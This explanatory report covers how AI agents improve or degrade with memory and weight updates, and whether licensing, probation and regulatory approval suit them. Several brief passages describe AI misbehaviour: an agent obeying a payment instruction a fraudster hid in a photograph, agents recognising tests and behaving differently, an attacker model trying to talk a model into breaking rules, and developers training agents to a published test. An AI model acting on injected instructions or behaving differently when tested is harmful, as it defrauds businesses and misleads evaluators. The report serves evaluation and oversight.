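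After question 20, some of the database's tables and columns get new names or formats, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.21 per question when it started each one fresh and 0.55 with experience. Its normalised gain of 43.6% was the highest in this domain.

Across all six domains, the best normalised gain was 25.4%, achieved by an agent that kept its full history in the text the model reads. Asawa and colleagues compared this method with several designs that process experience before storing it. In the notepad design, the model keeps its own page of notes. The program Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and another program, ACE, revises a playbook after each task.

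| Model | How the agent kept its experience | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.20 |
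| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |

None of the dedicated memory designs clearly beat full history, the simplest method. They did worse in three of these five comparisons, Mem0 tied, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini, though by less than the margin of error. ACE cost more than three times as much as full history for less than half the gain.

Gain needs to appear alongside the score itself. For example, the notepad with Sonnet had a respectable gain of 18.2%, but it started from a low base, and its final scores were barely above those of GPT-5.4 starting fresh.

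Asawa and colleagues found that agents often clung to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Other agents overreacted to the latest result. In the sales domain, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame and forecast 228 sales for 2039. In the next round, after receiving a nearly identical score, it decided it had underestimated demand and raised the 2039 forecast to 499.

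Some of the apparent learning was also relearning after conditions changed. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on the first task after each change. Its gain came on later tasks, after it had received feedback under the new conditions.

The stated margins of error probably understate the uncertainty, because the team ran each agent only once without experience. Chance matters most in poker. Four GPT-5.4 agents with different memory designs each played 120 hands without any memory of earlier hands, and they won between 81 and 142 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes). Memory can't explain that spread, so a gain of 20 or 30 big blinds is weak evidence of learning.

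### Why other tests give different numbers

Four other studies from 2026 tested the effect of practice in different ways. Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. Guan, Wang and colleagues arranged 100 tasks from easy to hard in each of five fields, including law and finance, for *ContinualSkillBench*. *Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 series of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. Tablan and colleagues gave agents 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank and let them save a rule after each attempt.

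| Study | What the agent repeats | What the study compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Each game, 5 or 10 times | The last few attempts with the first few | Best gain of 27.1 points |
| Guan and colleagues | Different tasks that need related skills | The same tasks with and without earlier experience | Average score up 0.078, with gains in 14 of 15 cases |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Different assignments in the same job | One attempt with two attempts and feedback | Median rise of 5.3 percentage points |
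| Tablan and colleagues | The same task, 4 times | The same agent with and without memory | Success up from 24.8% to 39.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 |

Some of the differences disappear when the results are put on a common scale. With a perfect score as the maximum, Guan and colleagues' average result is a normalised gain of about 14%, and Tablan and colleagues' Sonnet 5 result is about 20%. Both are within the range that Asawa and colleagues found.

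The result from *Continual Learning Exam* doesn't fit on this scale because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience. A second attempt helps even an agent that remembers nothing from earlier assignments. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. But an agent that learned nothing and passed 75% of the assignments it reached would do almost the same, at about 46% and 24%. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a separate run with the agent's memory reset before each series.

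Li and colleagues also use a slightly different measure from gain as defined here. They compare later attempts with earlier ones, so an agent that learns most of a game's rules on its first attempt shows little improvement. With the model Kimi K3, a method called EvoTest improved by only 1.8 points between early and late attempts, compared with 16.9 for full history. Yet both methods averaged 16.1 points more than the same model without memory. EvoTest either learned very early or had a scaffold that helped from the start. Chance also affects these figures, since Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points between early and late attempts when it had no memory between them.

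### Repeated tasks and new ones

An agent may improve at tasks it has already seen without getting better at new ones. The study by Tablan and colleagues can help distinguish the two, because each agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any. By the end of that first round, an agent's memory contained lessons from most of the other tasks, but Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the round, close to the 22 it solved without memory. By the fourth round it solved 48.

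Nearly all the improvement therefore came from attempting the same task again. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule. They argue that the agent did more than store answers, since the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. For the retailer, such memory could help with a fault that recurs every week, but the study gives little reason to expect better decisions on an unfamiliar claim.

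Li and colleagues tested whether agents' learning transfers by changing a game's characters or layout between attempts while keeping its rules. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5's rate of improvement dropped only from 4.1 to 3.5, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster in the changing games. Agents whose learning transferred well had worked out why an action succeeded. Others remembered details such as a dish's position on a menu, and kept choosing that position after the menu changed.

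The type of feedback also matters. With the open-weights model Mistral Large, Tablan and colleagues compared two types:

| Feedback after each attempt | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or feedback | 6.4% | 13 |
| Whether the attempt succeeded | 10.3% | 16 |
| The same, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 32 |

The corrections in the study listed every action the agent should have taken. To provide the same detail, the retailer would need a clerk to write out the correct steps for each failed request. The study's feedback was also always correct, whereas the retailer's finance team might notice only 40 of 200 wrongful payments. If the agent treated the other 160 as successes, it would save the reasoning behind them as lessons to repeat, so poor monitoring can make the agent worse as well as making its record inaccurate.

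The study is also limited because each condition ran only once and its authors work for the company whose memory product they tested. Its results show that pass^*k*, which measures how often an agent succeeds in all *k* runs, can miss learning. Mistral's learning did not show up in its pass^4, which was 3.1% in all three conditions, because an agent that fails once, learns and then succeeds three times still scores zero.

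### Full histories and stored lessons

Guan and colleagues also compared keeping a full history with writing explicit lessons. Their agents could save "skills" (reusable written instructions) and revise them after each task. In tests with two models and three fields, the average score was 0.469 when agents started fresh and 0.585 when they had only the history and feedback. Maintaining skills as well did not raise the average further (0.582).

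Agents with saved skills did better on exact-answer tasks in five of six comparisons, while agents with only their history did better on open-ended tasks in five of six. A written procedure may keep an agent's output consistent but also lead it to apply an old solution to a problem that needs a new one. The older model GPT-4o saved more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so the size of an agent's memory is a poor sign of how much it has learned.

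In the games, full history did best on every measure with Kimi K3, but with Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest average score. Li and colleagues explain the Kimi result by saying that a full history preserves the original evidence, so the agent can reconsider a wrong conclusion, while a summary may preserve only the conclusion.

Full history therefore seems to work well for short sequences, but the retailer couldn't use it for long. If the log of each refund request ran to 2,000 words, one day at full release would produce 20 million words, far more than the agent could reread before each decision. The retailer would have to select from the logs or summarise them, which would bring back some of the errors that full history avoids. It could reduce these errors by storing each lesson with a link to the requests it came from, much as Li and colleagues suggest.

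### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar visual environments in which an agent has to learn by acting. Levels unlock in order, and later ones draw on what the agent worked out earlier. People can solve all the environments. The benchmark measures learning within an environment, though Li and colleagues note that the scores also depend on how well a model handles images.

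Scores rose quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. This rise suggests that newer models are much better at learning within a task. It doesn't show that any one agent improved with months of use, because each score came from a different model.

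The 62.7% score came from the foundation's standard scaffold. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that, on the same day, the same model scored 99.9% in a scaffold that uses context-management features OpenAI designed. Context management controls which parts of the agent's earlier work the model can still read, so it can determine whether a discovery on one level is available on the next.

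Changing only the scaffold changed the score by about 37 percentage points. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models, because other models can run in the same scaffold. A company that plans to use OpenAI's scaffold would learn more from the 99.9% score, and one with its own scaffold can't assume it would get either result. A regulator who wants to know the most a model can do should test it in the best scaffold available, since a standard one could make a capable model look safe. Neither score measures how much the agent improved with practice, because there is no matching run in which the agent forgets what it learned on earlier levels.

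Scaffolds also made a large difference in the other benchmarks. In the games, Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points in OpenCode, a general coding scaffold, and by 27.1 in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 14.5 points in OpenCode and by 22.2 in OpenAI's Codex. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in one scaffold and 16.8% in another. A tester should therefore try a model in a different scaffold before concluding that it learns slowly.

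### Updating the weights from use

Notes and histories leave the model itself unchanged. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that trains a model on its own work while the model is in use. The system stores each completed conversation with a score, trains a small set of added weights on a random selection of recent conversations, and loads the updated weights into the running model.

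The test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to follow complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Results were measured after 100 scenarios.

| Method | Scenarios in which the model kept to the rules | Loss on earlier scenarios after further learning |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Past examples in the model's context | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
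| Best method of updating the weights | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The normalised gain from updating the weights was about 66%, far above the gains from memory in the other studies. But the 75.2% average behind that figure includes scenarios the model had already trained on. Its average on scenarios it had not yet reached was 61.2%, which implies a normalised gain of about 47%, still a large improvement. The past examples made the model slightly worse overall.

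It isn't clear how far this result applies to the refund agent. A small model may be poor at using examples in its context, so a leading model might show a smaller difference between the two methods. The study also covers only one kind of task, in which software could score every attempt. Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype and plan to test it on more models and agent tasks.

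Updating the weights also creates new risks. Training on new work can overwrite what a model knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The 4.2-point loss measures forgetting only within the same kind of task, so whether the model got worse at anything else is unknown. In a separate test of how long to reuse old conversations, performance improved with longer reuse up to a point, then collapsed. Bad lessons are also harder to find and remove in the weights than in written notes, which a retailer can read and delete. The retailer would have to restore an earlier copy of the model and lose the good lessons too.

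### How experience makes agents worse

The clearest decline in Continual Learning Bench was in poker. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds when it started each hand fresh, but 115 when it kept its notes. That drop is much larger than the spread between fresh runs. The opponent's style changed four times during the 120 hands, so notes that helped against one style may have lost money against the next. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse when it kept its full history, winning 95 big blinds compared with 197 when it started fresh.

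A memory can be false from the start if the agent draws too broad a conclusion. In one of the games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an Opus 5 agent using EvoTest added a rule to its instructions against trying many others, including one that would have worked. Such a rule is hard to correct, because an agent that follows it never tries the combination that would prove it wrong. The refund agent could similarly refuse every claim for lamps after one fraudulent claim for a broken lamp. It could then learn of its mistake only if customers complained.

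Other memories start out true and become stale. In Continual Learning Bench, a database change put updated electronics prices in a new column but left the old column in place. An agent relying on its memory could still run its old query and get a plausible answer from outdated prices, with no error message. Suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but the refund agent's notes still say 30. If 3% of requests fall between those two limits, the agent could wrongly pay 300 refunds a day.

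Tablan and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing their agents to follow the bank's policy documents whenever these conflicted with memory. The agents also saved lessons only after a task had ended and its outcome was known. Memory did little harm to Mistral's performance on tasks it could already solve. Of the 13 tasks it solved at least once without memory, it still solved 11 when it learned from verdicts and 10 when it learned from corrections. Tablan and colleagues attribute losses of that size to chance.

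Summarising can also remove information. Zahn and Chana found that compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it and silently dropped limits on the agent's behaviour. For the refund agent, a lost fact might cause an extra lookup, but a lost instruction never to refund gift cards could cause a wrongful payment. The retailer should keep such rules outside the text that the agent summarises.

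It isn't known whether these problems grow over months of use. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 tasks, which the refund agent would complete in about 17 minutes at full release. A longer sequence gives the agent more chances to correct false memories, but also more chances to form them and more old notes to confuse with new ones.

### Keeping a record for an agent that learns

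Memory makes an agent's track record a less reliable guide to its future performance, because the agent changes after each task and one saved lesson can affect hundreds of its decisions. If many copies of the agent share a memory, a single false lesson can reach all of them at once.

The simplest solution is to freeze the memory while the retailer counts failures. At 100 requests a day, that would stop the agent from learning for 30 days. The retailer could instead save a dated copy of the memory each week, record which copy was in use for each request, and treat a large change between copies as an update that needs testing.

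An evaluator can measure how much an agent gains from practice by running it with its memory, and a fresh copy without that memory, on the same requests. These should be recent requests that the agent has no notes on. Suppose the fresh copy makes 60 wrongful payments in 30,000 requests and the experienced one makes 45. The share of requests without a wrongful payment rises from 99.80% to 99.85%, which is 25% of the possible improvement (the normalised gain). At full release, the memory would prevent about five wrongful payments a day.

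The retailer should repeat this comparison after replacing the model, because the new model may not benefit from the old one's notes. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read the memory Sonnet 5 had built, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read Mistral's. But they also cite a study in which one model performed worse with another model's memory than with none. If the experienced copy of the refund agent does worse than the fresh one, the retailer can test the dated copies of its memory to find the last one that helped.

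## Whether licensing and probation for people suit agents

A new driver or doctor typically passes an examination, works under supervision, receives wider permission in steps, and may face further checks years later. Regulators could copy this system for AI agents, and several researchers have proposed versions of it. Restricted permission suits agents well, but probation suits them less well because it works partly by giving people time to learn, and many agents don't learn from their work.

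### How people qualify

A profession usually checks its members more than once. According to NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, an official may verify that candidates in medicine and other professions have finished the required education before they sit an examination, then that they passed it, and finally that they hold every credential the job needs. Doctors in the United States also treat patients under supervision, as residents, before they practise alone.

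Deciding whether a person is qualified is partly a personal judgement. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* describes qualifying military pilots as largely a trust process. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. The engineers who clear the aircraft rely on the officer's judgement, because they certify the aircraft as safe only when a qualified pilot flies it.

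The best data on what happens after the examination come from driving. Many places use graduated licensing, which lets new drivers into harder conditions step by step. In New Jersey, a learner drives under supervision for at least six months, then holds an intermediate licence for at least a year. Intermediate drivers may drive alone, but they may not use a phone or drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and they may usually carry only one passenger. A full licence removes these limits.

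Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2014) followed 410,230 people who began driving alone in New Jersey between the ages of 17 and 20 (*Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience*). The group's monthly crash rate fell from 229 per 10,000 drivers in the first month to 169 in the sixth and 98 in the 24th. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak also found that crash rates fell most steeply in the first six months (*Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months*).

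Drivers grow older as they gain experience, so Curry and colleagues compared people of the same age. Among those who had just turned 18, people with a year's driving experience had 141 crashes per 10,000 drivers in a month, and those in their first month of driving had 212. This suggests that practice matters, although people who get a licence early may differ from those who wait. The rates are also per driver rather than per mile, so they depend on how much each group drove.

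Interviews give some idea of what drivers learn from practice. Day, Thompson and colleagues interviewed 13 new British drivers up to three times each for *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (2018). Within two months the drivers could steer and change gear without thinking, which left more attention for the road, and they felt better able to predict what other drivers would do. They also drove faster. Seven said that switching to a different car after the test had set them back.

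Supervised driving is a poor guide to how someone will drive alone. According to NIH's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018), teenagers were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence as in their last three months on a learner's permit. Simons-Morton and Ehsani point out in *Learning to Drive Safely* (2016) that supervisors choose the conditions and their presence influences the driver, both of which can hide weaknesses.

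### The argument for copying the system

The case for licensing agents as we license people rests on three premises:

1. A short examination is enough, because candidates share ordinary abilities that nobody needs to test.
2. Early practice teaches candidates as well as measuring them.
3. Each person fails separately, so one mistaken licence does limited harm.

If all three conditions hold, a regulator can test a candidate for an hour, impose some restrictions and let the candidate learn the rest through experience, but none of the conditions holds fully for an agent.

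**Shared abilities.** American driving tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and control of the car. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, point out that no state checks whether a candidate can recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, presumably because everyone can. Computer vision at the time often couldn't recognise them. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems, similarly noted in Duke Today (2018) that stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign.

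Language models have improved a great deal since then, but their abilities are still uneven in ways that an examiner of people wouldn't expect. A refund agent might answer every question about the refund policy correctly and still obey an instruction to pay that a fraudster has typed into a photograph. An examination written for clerks wouldn't test for this, and making it longer helps only if the examiner knows which abilities to add.

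Even for people, a driving test predicts crashes only modestly. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 first-time applicants in Ohio. After adjustment for age, income and time on a permit, each extra failed attempt was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8% more in the first year. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, a plan for a new trial, describes the state examination as covering a limited set of procedural skills. Human licensing therefore depends heavily on what happens after the test.

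**Learning from practice.** Sivak and Schoettle argue that a self-driving car either has the hardware and software for a situation or doesn't. Driving by day won't make it better at night if night driving needs different sensors. Likewise, a refund agent with frozen weights and no memory could decide 10,000 claims about late parcels without getting better at damage claims. Suppose it makes wrongful payments on 2% of requests, or 200 a day at full release. After two years it would still make 200 a day, compared with about 86 if it improved as New Jersey's drivers did.

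This argument is too strong for agents that keep a memory or update their weights, because they can improve with use. In tests, though, the gains from memory were mostly modest. Restrictions are still useful for an agent that can't learn, because they limit the damage while the retailer counts its failures.

The New Jersey data also show that crash rates jumped when restrictions were lifted. Drivers who moved to a full licence as soon as they could, in their 13th month, had 158 crashes per 10,000 that month, compared with 127 for those who kept the intermediate licence. Among drivers who moved in the 18th month, the rate was 188, compared with 104. Curry and colleagues checked whether the drivers who moved had been more dangerous all along, and found that each group's rate jumped only in the month it moved. They couldn't tell whether these drivers had begun to drive more, or differently.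 Either way, the drivers were less safe without restrictions than their records under them suggested, and the retailer should expect the same risk when it raises the refund agent's $50 cap.

An examiner who wrongly passes an agent makes a larger mistake than one who wrongly passes a person, because every copy of the agent has the same fault. Suppose each of 100 clerks has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule on gift cards. On average one clerk will get it wrong, and the chance that more than five do is below one in 1,000. If 100 copies of one agent replace the clerks, and the agent has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 copies get it wrong at once.

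Penalties designed for individuals also work badly for agents. New drivers in Great Britain lose their licence if they collect six penalty points in their first two years (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024, *Driver2020*). If 1,000 copies of an agent collected one point each, no copy would be near the limit, although together they would have 1,000 points. Points would have to count against the agent's exact configuration, and removing the licence would stop every copy. A company that has replaced its clerks with the agent might then have nobody to do the work. However, one repair would also fix every copy.

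### What an examiner can do with an agent

An examiner can test many copies of an agent at once, which is impossible with a person. If the refund agent takes two minutes per request, 100 copies can work through 3,000 requests in an hour, whereas a driving examiner sees one drive. Physical tests of machines can be repeated more often than a driving test, but not as quickly as tests of software. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes driving cars in automated mode at 40 miles per hour towards an inflatable pedestrian, a test that her team repeated a couple of hundred times. She reports that one driver-assistance system on the market couldn't reliably detect a pedestrian. Even if a system had passed all 200 runs, its true miss rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 1.5%, according to the zero-failure bound.

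The examiner can also return an agent to an earlier state and repeat a case with one detail changed, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. If the refund agent pays a false damage claim, the examiner can remove the photograph, run the claim again and see whether the agent still pays. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, as Cummings notes, so the examiner needs several runs of each version to separate the effect of the photograph from chance.

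Learning is much easier to study in agents than in people, because an examiner can run one agent twice on the same requests, once with its memory and once without. Curry and colleagues had to compare different people to estimate the effect of a year's experience.

If practice makes the agent worse, the retailer can restore an earlier copy, which is impossible with a clerk who has picked up bad habits. But this doesn't recover any money already paid out.

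If a test is easy to repeat, candidates can keep trying until they pass. In Ohio, 30% of applicants failed their first road test, yet 95% eventually got a licence. A developer could submit ten versions of an agent in a day. Even if each version were so unreliable that it had only a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The examiner should therefore use new cases each time and publish the number of attempts, since the number of attempts was itself a sign of risk in Ohio.

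### Proposals for licensing machines

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' interview *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, Cummings argues for adapting driving tests to driverless cars. She observes that we certify drivers by how they perform on an agreed set of tests, not by examining their brains cell by cell. She wants similar tests for cars, such as a vision test. The tests would have to be flexible enough to cope with new ways of writing software. She would let a group of interested parties set the pass mark, and she expects the standards to change over time.

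This approach suits AI agents because nobody can yet tell how reliable a large language model is by inspecting its weights. It also lets a regulator apply one test to agents with quite different designs. But Cummings's own example of the stickers shows that regulators can't simply reuse the human test. Developers can also train their agents towards an agreed test, and an agent that has practised the published cases may do much worse on others.

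It can also be difficult to decide which answers a test should count as right. Sivak and Schoettle describe how drivers routinely exceed the speed limit a little or roll through stop signs, so a car that obeys every rule can be dangerous when it merges into fast traffic. They ask whether a self-driving car should pass its test by obeying the law or by breaking it. The retailer has the same problem if its best clerks refund loyal customers a day after the deadline, because an examiner who marks agents against the written policy will fail the one that behaves most like those clerks.

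Others have proposed road tests for machines in more detail. In The Hill, staff of Mcity, a research partnership at the University of Michigan, describe a two-part safety assessment that includes a "Driver's Licensing Test" of competence on the road. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. Building trust in an agent helps only if the agent deserves it, and watching it issue 20 correct refunds would give an examiner very little evidence that it does.

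Restricted licences may be the most useful part of the human system. Sivak and Schoettle reject graduated licensing as a way for cars to learn, but they accept a provisional licence that excludes conditions a car can't yet handle, such as night and snow. The manufacturer would later improve the car and put it through an unrestricted test. For the refund agent, a provisional licence might cover late parcels and exclude damage claims. To earn the wider licence, the agent would have to be updated and then pass a test on damage claims, however many late parcels it had dealt with.

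*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research body, extends the idea to systems whose behaviour changes over time. Under its proposal, an authority would license a system only within operating limits that testing has identified, and evidence would build up throughout development and use. Some licences would cover a particular combination of person and machine. The retailer could likewise approve the refund agent only for use with a trained clerk who reviews its least confident decisions.

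Medicine offers a different model. An engineer who develops autonomous shuttles argued in World Economic Forum (2018) that self-driving vehicles should go through a process like the one for new medicines. This comparison avoids two of the weak premises, because patients don't expect a drug to improve with practice and every dose shares the same faults. It fits agents less well in other ways, because a drug's formula stays the same after approval and nobody tries to trick it.

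### Vetting an agent like a job candidate

A guide to trial programmes on the legal site Mondaq bases its advice to companies buying agents on hiring rather than licensing. It recommends vetting an agent like a job candidate, by checking whether it can do the job, is safe and is worth the money. The company should first define the job, including which data and tools the agent may use and how much it may spend. A purchasing agent might draft orders below a set value but need a person's permission to send them.

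The guide recommends that the trial cover ordinary work, ambiguous requests, broken tools and attempts to exceed the agent's authority. It also recommends measuring how many errors the human reviewers catch, which may matter as much as the agent's error rate. When the trial ends, the company should actively decide whether to move to full use, rather than letting that happen automatically.

The comparison with hiring is useful for these questions but works poorly after an agent is chosen. An employer can expect the person who passed the interview to be the one who starts work, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. The guide therefore suggests a contract that bars the supplier from widening the agent's access or autonomy without written approval. It warns that such a contract mostly settles who pays for a failure and doesn't prevent one.

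The company also has to decide which people to compare the agent with. METR's 2025 paper on time horizons found that outside contractors were much slower than a project's own maintainers at the same software tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people, so it depends on which people are timed. If a contractor needs five hours for a repair that a maintainer makes in one, an agent that succeeds on half of such repairs has a time horizon of five hours when compared with the contractor and one hour when compared with the maintainer.

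Both figures are correct, but the first applies to companies that would otherwise hire a contractor, and the second applies to companies with their own maintainers, which save much less time by using the agent.

The choice of which clerks to compare the agent with matters as much for errors. Suppose a temporary clerk decides 3% of refund requests wrongly, an experienced clerk 0.5% and the agent 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, replacing temporary clerks with the agent would prevent 200 wrong decisions a day, while replacing experienced clerks would add 50. A supplier that reports its agent "beats human clerks" may have compared it with new clerks.

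Contractors lack the maintainers' knowledge of the project, so at least part of the gap between them probably comes from experience. An agent that starts every task fresh is in much the same position as a contractor on the first day, so comparing it with a maintainer mixes the effects of its capability and its knowledge of the project. To separate the two, a tester could compare the fresh agent with newcomers and, once it has built up notes, with maintainers.

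### Two agents and three tests

Suppose agent A makes an error on 2% of tasks and never improves. Agent B starts at 4% and halves its error rate every 1,000 tasks. After *n* tasks, B's error rate is

0.04 × 2^(−*n*/1,000)

Adding up this rate over all the tasks gives B's expected total of errors:

57.7 × (1 − 2^(−*n*/1,000))

A's expected total is 0.02 × *n*.

| Tasks completed | A's error rate | B's error rate | A's total errors | B's total errors |
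|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 2% | 2.8% | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 20 | 29 |
| 2,300 | 2% | 0.8% | 46 | 46 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 60 | 50 |

After 1,000 tasks, B is as reliable as A, but by then it has made about nine more errors than A. It needs another 1,300 tasks to make up for them.

In a first-day test of 1,000 cases, with both agents starting fresh on each one, A would make about 20 errors and B about 40. The tester would choose A, which is the right choice for the first day's work. With only 100 cases, B would do at least as well as A about 27% of the time by luck.

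The result of a probation period depends on its length. After 1,000 live tasks, B has 29 errors to A's 20, so an employer who compares totals would dismiss B just as its error rate fell to A's. After 3,000 tasks, the same employer would keep B. Counting only recent errors helps, because in the last 1,000 of those 3,000 tasks A would make 20 errors and B about seven.

A learning-curve test gives both agents the same long sequence of past tasks, with feedback after each, and counts the errors in every block of 1,000. B would make about 29 errors in the first block, 14 in the second and 7 in the third, while A would make 20 in each. The tester would choose A for a job of fewer than 2,300 tasks and B for a longer one. The tester can reduce the effects of luck and task order by running several copies of each agent through the sequence in different orders, as Asawa and colleagues did with five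 runs per task.

Extending the curve beyond the test is risky. If B's error rate kept halving, it would be below one in 25,000 by B's 10,000th task, which no one should believe without direct evidence. Choosing between A and B doesn't require extending the curve that far. B would still overtake A at about 2,330 tasks if its error rate stopped falling at 1%, but would stay about nine errors behind if it stopped at 2%.

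Whether B makes fewer errors than A also depends on how long B keeps what it has learned. Suppose the retailer gives it 100 requests a day and every update wipes its memory. If updates come every 30 days, B makes 50 errors between updates and A makes 60, but if they come every 14 days, B makes 36 and A makes 28. If ten copies of B share the work but not their memories, each learns from only a tenth of it, so together they need 23,000 tasks to break even with A instead of 2,300.

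A human beginner has to make many of these early errors on the job, but B could make them on past requests whose correct outcome the retailer knows. After 2,000 such requests, B would start real work with an error rate of 1%, half of A's, without having affected any customers. This works only if practice on past requests makes B better at handling new ones, and practice hardly helped in the tests with a simulated bank.

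### Matching the method to the agent

For a frozen agent without memory, the best method is a large examination drawn from real work, followed by a limited release that measures its failure rate. The length of that release should depend on how many requests the retailer needs to support its claim about the failure rate, not on how many months a person needs to settle into a job. If the agent fails too often, the retailer should return it to its developer, because a longer probation won't improve it.

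The examination may not match the real mix of requests, or the agent may recognise the test and behave differently, so the agent still needs the limited release. A frozen agent can also become out of date. A clerk who hears that the return period has changed will normally adjust, but an agent with the old period in its instructions won't. The retailer should therefore recheck the agent at fixed dates as well as after each known change.

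An agent with memory needs a learning-curve test and then an examination. The retailer would run the agent through a few thousand past requests, compare it with a fresh copy, and change a rule halfway through to see whether the agent drops its old notes. It would then save the agent's memory and examine the agent with that saved memory on new requests. The examination shows how reliable the agent is now, and the learning curve shows whether further practice is likely to help.

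This method can make learning look easier than it will be in real use, where feedback is less complete. If the retailer saves a new copy of the memory every week, it will also have to test each copy on past requests, since none will be in use long enough to build a strong record.

When an agent's weights change with use, every update produces a different model, so a single examination soon goes out of date. IDA notes that comprehensive testing is impractical or impossible for systems whose response to the same input can change. The retailer could keep two copies of the agent. One would handle requests with its weights frozen, while the other learned from completed requests without acting on any. Every 1,000 requests, the retailer would examine the learning copy and, if it passed, freeze it and put it to work. Each working copy could then be judged as a frozen agent, and the retailer could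 go back to the previous one if the new one failed.

This system slows improvement. B would have a failure rate of 4% for its first 1,000 tasks, then 2%, 1% and 0.5%. It would overtake A after about 3,670 tasks instead of 2,300, even if every check were instant and every update passed. Letting the working copy learn directly avoids the delay but leaves the retailer exposed to bad updates between checks. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 5% just after a check, the agent would make about 50 wrongful payments in the next 1,000 requests, which it would handle in less than two and a half hours at full release.

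## What regulators require before and after release

In December 2026, a retailer in California or the European Union can release an AI agent that handles refunds without any authority's approval. A company that wants to run driverless taxis in San Francisco needs a permit for each stage of testing and another to serve the public, and the state can suspend these permits immediately.

A regulator can require approval before use, grant permission in stages, require evidence gathered during use, or require only disclosure. The most capable general-purpose agents fall mostly under disclosure rules, so their developers decide when to release them.

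### Approval before use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices, including AI software that reads scans, before companies may sell them. Its decision covers one version of the device, but software changes often. If each version of the refund agent had to wait 60 days for approval and the retailer finished a new one every month, two newer versions and any fixes they contained would always be waiting.

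Congress gave device makers a way round this problem in 2022. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the plan and the device together. The agency's guidance asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner
- a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and the way the maker will release it
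- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks

The maker can release an update that follows the plan without a new application. A significant change outside the plan usually needs one.

A plan for the refund agent might let the retailer replace the agent's memory every month if the new copy makes at most 10% more wrongful payments than the last one on the same requests. Twelve updates could each meet that limit and together triple the rate of wrongful payments (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). The retailer should compare each new copy with the version the regulator approved as well as with the last one.

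Such plans suit developers who know in advance what will change, but they are less suited to a general-purpose agent because a new language model may alter everything the agent does.

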